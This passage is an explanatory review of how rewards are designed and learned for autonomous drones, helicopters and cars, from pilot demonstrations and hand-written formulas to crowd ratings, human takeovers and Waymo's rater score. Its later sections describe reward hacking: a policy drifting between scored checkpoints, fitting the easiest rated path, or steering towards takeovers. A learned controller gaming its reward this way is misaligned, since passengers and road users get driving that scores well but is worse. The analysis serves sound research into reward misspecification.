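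The method needs someone who can already perform the task, at least roughly. The team found two partial ways round this.

One approach was to edit a demonstration. If a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can let the air rushing up through the rotor keep it turning, then use the rotor's stored energy to land softly. For the last part of the descent, the researchers slowed down the pilot's best attempt so that it ended with no forward speed. The helicopter made 25 such landings, all gentle and without damage.

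The other was to build a harder stunt from an easier one. In the manoeuvre called chaos, which many pilots consider the hardest, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers rewrote the control problem so that it ignored which way the nose pointed, then added a spin of 320 degrees per second. They could not have got that step from a recording, because it depended on their understanding of helicopter mechanics.

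Someone also has to choose the features, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens when the expert cares about something missing from the list. In the hovering example, a policy could match the pilot's drift and effort while flying closer to spectators, and the comparison would not reveal the difference. A very long list avoids this problem but requires more demonstrations, because the bound on the number needed grows with the number of features.

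Researchers still use the 2004 method when a reward has many parts. In *Joint Path planning and Power Allocation of a Cellular-Connected UAV*, Shamsoshoara, Lotfi and colleagues (2023) applied it to a simulated drone that has to reach its destination while sending data over a mobile network and limiting interference with other users. They found it unintuitive to define a reward for all these aims, so they learned one from an expert's flights in the simulator. The drone performed as well as the expert. It also coped with situations the expert had never encountered, such as being blown off course. A policy that directly copied the expert's actions did worse there, because copying gives no guidance in unfamiliar states, whereas the learned reward still applies.

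### Aerobatics from a hand-written reward

More recent work has returned to formulas. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a quadrotor to perform aerobatics without any pilot's recordings. A person places a series of waypoints, each specifying a position and a tilt, and the reward adds up four terms:

- When the drone passes through a waypoint, it earns a fixed bonus plus points for how closely it matches the position and tilt.
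- It loses points for rotating fast.
- It loses points for changing its commands abruptly.
- It loses points when its nose points away from its direction of travel.

The drone receives the main reward only at the waypoints, so an untrained policy would almost never get it. Han and colleagues therefore started early attempts just before a waypoint, where success is easy, and moved the start further back as the policy improved. This worked better than adding a shaping reward for every reduction in position or tilt error, which they say made the policy too greedy. Their shaping reward closely resembles potential-based shaping, so it may have hindered learning without changing which policy was best.

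In simulation, the drone finished a course in an average of 12.3 seconds, compared with 16.9 for a recent method that plans a path and then follows it. Its average tilt error at the waypoints was 10 degrees, compared with 23 for the other method. A real drone flew upside down through a gate that was moving sideways at about 1 metre per second, while cameras around the room tracked the drone and the gate.

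These waypoints succeeded where the hand-written tic-toc path had failed partly because they specify less of the flight. A waypoint sets the drone's position and tilt at a single moment, and training finds a flyable route to the next one. The Stanford team had to specify every moment of the stunt. The physics was also easier to handle. Han and colleagues trained on a simple quadrotor model, with random changes to its drag, control response and delays, whereas the Stanford team needed the pilot's flights to correct its helicopter model.

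The formula contains a good deal of piloting knowledge, even though nobody had to demonstrate these stunts. The waypoints describe manoeuvres that pilots invented, such as the power loop and the split-S. Han and colleagues added the term for the nose's direction because it makes the drone fly more like human pilots, and they chose thrust and rotation speeds as the commands partly because professional pilots steer that way. Someone with this knowledge has to write it into the waypoints and terms, which takes a different skill from flying the stunts.

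In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) compared both sources of knowledge on simulated jets at Turkish Aerospace, an aircraft manufacturer. For each manoeuvre, they built one reward around a test pilot's recorded flight and another around a path they had written themselves. Both rewards penalised errors in direction, roll and speed, and abrupt changes in the commands. Policies learned well from either. The written paths tended to give smoother flights, because they lacked the small irregularities in the pilots' flying, but these flights also looked less human.

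The weights again mattered less than the path. Cilan and colleagues weighted climb angle more heavily in a loop and roll more heavily in a barrel roll, but found that thorough tuning of the learning algorithm could produce equally capable policies with different weights. They call domain knowledge the most significant factor in designing a path. Much of their knowledge came from the pilots, since the researchers wrote their own paths only after studying the recordings and noticing, for instance, that a loop begins with the wings level and that the climb angle then increases steadily.

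## Training driving from human ratings, advice and takeovers

Only someone who can already do a task can demonstrate it. Recognising good driving takes less skill, so researchers have also trained vehicles from people's comparisons, explanations, takeovers and ratings. These methods spare the designer from writing a full reward formula, but training still maximises numbers derived from human judgements, and a policy can exploit those numbers too.

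### Crowd comparisons in three driving tasks

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a platform for collecting human feedback and paid about 100 people to use it, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. The raters watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers fitted a reward to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model and used that reward to score 1,000 recorded drives for each of three simulated tasks. They then trained policies on the scored recordings, without running them in the simulator during training.

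The table gives the share of test drives that succeeded. In the last column, a program chose the clip that earned more under the researchers' hand-written reward.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Crowd's choices | Program's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Cruising among aggressive drivers | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Turning left at a junction | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
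| Average | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The averages are almost equal, and the car trained on the crowd's choices did better only on the left turn. In one illustrated left turn, it waited behind another vehicle, while the car trained on the hand-written reward ran into that vehicle. Each figure comes from three training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.03, so the gap among aggressive drivers could be due to chance.

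The hand-written reward was also a weak baseline. Yuan and colleagues settled on its eight terms after several rounds of adjustment, but it still scores some drives that end in a crash above staying parked. A car earns one point per unit of distance travelled and loses 40 points for a collision. In the correct lane, a bonus of 0.3 per step cancels a time penalty of 0.3, so a parked car scores 0. If the distances are in metres, a car that drives 100 metres and then crashes scores 60.

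If a car stops within 20 metres of its goal, another term gives it 0.2 points for each metre remaining, so stopping 20 metres short earns 4 points and stopping 5 metres short earns only 1. This may be a misprint, and the reward for distance travelled outweighs it anyway.

Experts were still important to the crowd's success. The researchers gave the workers five example judgements with detailed explanations, and discarded labels from workers who disagreed too often with expert answers. In a trial on the left-turn task, the examples and the filter together raised agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. But if the experts had misjudged a type of driving, the filter would have discarded labels from the workers who judged it correctly.

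### Marking bad driving and explaining why

In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) let people explain what was wrong with a clip, which a choice between two clips does not show. Like Preference-Based Reward Repair, their method adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward that may be faulty.

After each round of training, the person watches the policy's ten highest-scoring drives and marks any stretch of bad driving. The person then explains the mark by pointing to a feature of the situation, pointing to the actions, or stating a rule. A program makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch, keeping whatever the explanation mentioned and randomising the rest. From these variants, a neural network learns to predict how many times the person has marked driving of that kind. The reward for the next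 round is

r = written reward − λ × predicted number of marks,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the policy keeps driving in a way the person dislikes, the marks accumulate and the penalty grows.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-lane motorway. The written reward covered collisions and speed but left out lane changes. The user objected to more than two lane changes in five steps, and gave the car's sideways position as the explanation. With λ at 2, about 123 marks over 50 rounds reduced lane changes to the level of a policy trained with a penalty for them. Values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak to do this in 50 rounds. In a small grid-world, however, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, and the researchers suspect the heavier penalty discouraged good moves as well as bad ones.

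The user in these experiments was a program that applied the same rule every time. A real person would have had to watch up to 500 drives on the motorway task and might have marked similar driving differently on different days.

An explanation can also introduce a new fault. The user mentioned only the car's sideways position, so the 10,000 variants have random traffic around the car. The network therefore learns that repeated lane changes are bad even when the car is avoiding other vehicles. Knox and colleagues found the same weakness in hand-written penalties for changing lanes. The user could avoid it by giving a more careful explanation, but would have to think of the exception first.

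### Taking the wheel instead of writing a reward

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car using human takeovers rather than scores, much as a driving instructor corrects a learner with a second set of controls. One person with seven years of driving experience kept their hands on a steering wheel while watching the policy drive, and pressed a paddle to take over when danger was approaching. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 65 minutes, and the person drove for roughly a quarter of the steps.

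The policy learns from values, which are estimates of how good each action is in each state. When the driver takes over, the method raises the value of what the driver did and lowers the value of what the policy was about to do. The usual learning rule then passes these values back to earlier moments. Suppose, for example, that steering round a parked van has a value of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. An action ten steps earlier that leads to this manoeuvre has a value of about 0.90.

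This gives the policy an unwanted incentive to get into situations where the driver takes over, because the driver's actions have high values. Huang and colleagues warn that it might veer towards the edge of the road for this reason. At the start of each takeover, they therefore subtract a penalty equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the driver's. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite.

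They also wrote a cost for disturbing the traffic behind. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model to predict how the average speed of the following cars will change, and equals

1 − e^−(change in speed).

This formula has the wrong sign. If the following cars slow down by 1 m/s, the cost is 1 − e, or about −1.7, and subtracting a negative cost rewards the car for slowing them. The error may be in the paper but not the code, since the trained policy disturbed traffic relatively little. Either way, it shows that a method without a reward function can still contain formulas that someone has to get right.

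The table compares policies on simulated roads they had not seen in training.

| Method | Successful drives | Collisions per test drive | Collisions during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward (SAC algorithm) | 83% | 0.87 | About 2,780 |
| Earlier takeover method (HACO) | 83% | 0.78 | 30 |
| HAIM-DRL | 85% | 0.76 | 30 |
| Human expert | 100% | 0.03 | Not applicable |

With takeovers, HAIM-DRL needed far less training than the policy with the hand-written reward, which took a million steps and about 42 hours to reach similar results. But it still had about 25 times as many collisions per drive as the human expert. Its advantage over the earlier takeover method in success and collisions is too small to mean much. It disturbed traffic clearly less often than that method, at a rate of 0.0023 against 0.038, and Huang and colleagues had added a hand-written penalty specifically for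 that.

Thirty collisions would be far too many on a real road, and they happened even though the supervisor was attentive and expected trouble, unlike Uber's operator in Tempe. An hour of supervision also covers only the dangers that arise in that hour. If no child runs into the road during that time, the supervisor can't demonstrate how to respond.

### Voice commands and preferences for drones

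Advice can also change the reward, the action or both. In *Reinforcement Learning for UAV control with Policy and Reward Shaping* (Millán-Arias, Contreras and colleagues, 2022), a simulated drone had to cross a 10-metre square and leave through an opening. At each step, there was a 15 per cent chance that an adviser would replace the drone's chosen action with a spoken command such as "go left", its reward with a spoken verdict such as "very bad", or both. A speech-recognition program turned the recorded advice into commands and points.

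With both kinds of advice, training time fell from 48.5 to 21.6 hours in an empty space and from 23.8 to 13.1 hours among pillars. Drones with advice on actions alone had the highest average reward, and those with advice on rewards alone had the lowest. These averages are harder to compare because a rating of "perfect" for reaching the target was worth 800 points, while the normal reward was 1,000.

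People recorded the commands, but the adviser choosing between them was a drone policy that had already learned the task. The experiment shows that good advice speeds up learning, but it did not test how well a person would give that advice. The time saved also does not count the time needed to train the adviser.

The adviser's verdicts repeated a flaw in the original reward. That reward gave 1.5 points for moving closer to the target and deducted 1 for moving away, so flying forward and back gained half a point. The adviser's values of 1 and −0.5 give the same gain. Flying to the target is still the better option here, because the reward for arriving is worth hundreds of points from the starting position, even after discounting. With a smaller arrival reward, following the advice would not have fixed the problem.

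In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used a real person's judgements for training and then flew a real drone. The task was the power loop, a continuous vertical circle. The annotator, who had also designed a hand-written reward for the manoeuvre, compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second simulator clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

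Their method trains five reward networks on the same choices. It treats disagreement between the networks as uncertainty about the reward and adds a bonus where they disagree, to encourage the policy to explore flying that the annotator has not yet judged. In tests where a program made the choices using the hand-written reward, policies trained with the method averaged 382 points on that reward, compared with 432 for policies trained on it directly and 239 for a standard preference method. Results varied widely across each method's three training runs.

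A 220-gram drone flew a power loop after training on a person's choices. It also flew a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. A pilot who can recognise a good stunt may therefore be able to teach it without demonstrating it or writing a reward formula.

With ties left out, the annotator agreed with the hand-written reward they had designed on only 60.7 per cent of pairs. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities that observers care about, such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible, but the annotator may also have been inconsistent, and the researchers did not measure how often the annotator would give the same answer twice. They also chose some pairs because the reward networks disagreed about them, which probably made those pairs harder to judge.

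The researchers point out that a viewer can see the shape of a flight but not how much energy the drone uses or how fast it is rotating. The camera angle also affects what the viewer sees.

### How Waymo scores a planned path

A choice between two drives does not say whether either is acceptable. The robotaxi company Waymo instead asks trained raters for marks out of ten. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds in the road or a scooter falling in front of the car. The rating process has four steps:

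1. A rater finds the earliest moment when the unusual event is visible.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds, and a program reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The rater selects three, including at least one good path.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The rater can deduct more when a path has several faults.

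These deductions are a small hand-written reward. Under the written rules, a path whose only fault is a collision could keep 8 points, the same as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates. That is above the 6 points that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Raters may be stricter than the rules, but anyone who trains a policy on their marks should check whether they are.

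The rater feedback score then measures how closely a policy's planned path matches the rated paths 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated path has a box around its position at each of those times. For a car travelling at 11 m/s or faster, the 3-second box extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards, and the 5-second box extends 1.8 metres to each side and 7.2 metres forwards and backwards. The boxes are smaller at lower speeds.

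Let q be the planned path's sideways or lengthwise error, whichever is larger as a fraction of the box's limit. If the rated path has a mark of s, the planned path earns

s × 0.1^max(q − 1, 0).

It earns the full mark inside the box, but its score drops quickly outside. The final score is the average of the best results from the three rated paths at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose that at 3 seconds a fast car's planned path is half a metre from a path rated 10, so it earns 10. At 5 seconds it is 2.7 metres to the side of that path, so q is 1.5 and that path would give it only 3.2 points. But it is now inside the box of another path, rated 6, so it earns 6. The final score is 8, even though no rater has judged a path that starts like the first and ends like the second.

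The score avoids a flaw in the usual measure, which is the distance between the planned path and the recorded driver's path. That measure penalises a car for swerving left when the driver swerved right, even if both swerves were safe. Xu and colleagues found that models with small distance errors could still have poor rater scores. They also found that the rater score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each scene. This shows that the score responds to changes that should help, but it doesn't directly show that people prefer the higher-scoring paths.

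The score also lets a path be off by a metre to the side without losing points, even though a metre can be the difference between passing a cyclist and hitting one. Because the lowest score is 4, a harmless path that no rater selected can score the same as a path into a wall. The test does not carry out the plan either, so other drivers never react to it and the car never has to recover from its mistakes.

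### Two ways to exploit the rater score

These faults matter more when the score is used as a reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy could exploit the score in two ways, but does not show a policy doing either. The score checks the path at only two moments, so the path can drift between them without losing points. The score also uses the best match among the rated paths, so the policy can learn to fit whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy in the training scenes.

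They changed the reward to check the path every second from 1 to 5. They also replaced the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated paths:

R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ dᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(τsᵢ) / Σ e^(τsⱼ).

Here sᵢ is a path's mark, dᵢ falls from 1 towards 0 as the planned path moves away from it, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high marks. If three paths have marks of 10, 6 and 4, and τ is 0.3, their weights are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. Copying only the best path earns 6.8 points, compared with 1.2 for copying only the second. The policy cannot change the weights, because they depend only on the raters' marks.

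Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on 100 others, always using Waymo's original score for the test.

| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.70 |
| Original rater score | 7.99 |
| Five checking times only | 7.97 |
| Weighted sum only (τ = 1) | 8.15 |
| Both changes (τ = 1) | 8.13 |
| Both changes (τ = 0.3) | 8.21 |

The weighted sum seems to have helped, but the extra checking times did not raise the score. They may still have reduced drifting, which the original score cannot measure. The researchers used the 100 test scenes to choose the best moment in each training run, so all the scores after training are probably somewhat too high.

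The new reward can pull a car into the space between two good paths, even if there is debris between them. Suppose, with invented positions, that two paths are both rated 10 and are 2.5 metres apart at the 3-second point, while a third path, rated 4, is far away. With τ at 0.3 and the full-sized box, a car exactly on one of the good paths earns about 4.8 points at that moment. If it moves a metre towards the other good path, it stays inside the first path's box and earns more from the second, for a total of about 6.1.

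Part of the improvement came from training the policy on more varied paths. A policy that has imitated one recorded drive per scene tends to produce nearly identical paths, which all get similar scores. Lu and colleagues had their policy produce two paths for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning, braking and changing lanes. When they instead took all 16 paths from the one manoeuvre that a classifier predicted, the score on the training scenes kept rising to 8.16 while the test score fell from a peak of 7.86.

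They call this the standard sign of reward hacking, but it could also be ordinary overfitting, in which a policy learns the details of its training scenes instead of learning to drive well in general. Either way, the training reward was a poor guide to driving elsewhere, even after it had been corrected.

### Finding the faults in a learned reward

Collecting enough human judgements is practical for a single stunt, as Merk and colleagues did with 1,000 answers, but ordinary driving contains very few of the situations that matter most. Xu and colleagues estimate that the rare events in their dataset make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving, so 1,000 random pairs of clips would contain fewer than 0.6 such events on average. Someone therefore has to search for them. Waymo's staff wrote criteria for categories such as cyclists losing control and debris in the road, then checked the results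 by hand. A danger that fits none of the categories is likely to be missing from the ratings.

Collecting more ratings reduces random errors but not errors that all the raters share. If every rater watches from above, adding raters will not reveal that the braking would frighten a passenger. Filtering out disagreement can make this worse, because a rater who disagrees may have noticed something the others missed. Raters can also disagree because their interests differ. A cyclist and a taxi passenger could reasonably rank the same overtaking manoeuvre differently, and averaging their answers gives each of them a weight that nobody chose.

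The methods also differ in how easy their results are to inspect. Lu and colleagues could find faults in Waymo's score by reading it, because a short formula connects the raters' marks to the reward. A reward network fitted to the crowd's choices has no such formula, but an engineer can still test it on example drives, as with the learned critics described earlier, or compare its rankings with those of new raters. HAIM-DRL learns only values, which estimate how good an action is given what the car will do next. It has no separate reward that an engineer could use to score and compare two recorded drives, so the engineer has to look for faults in the driving itself.
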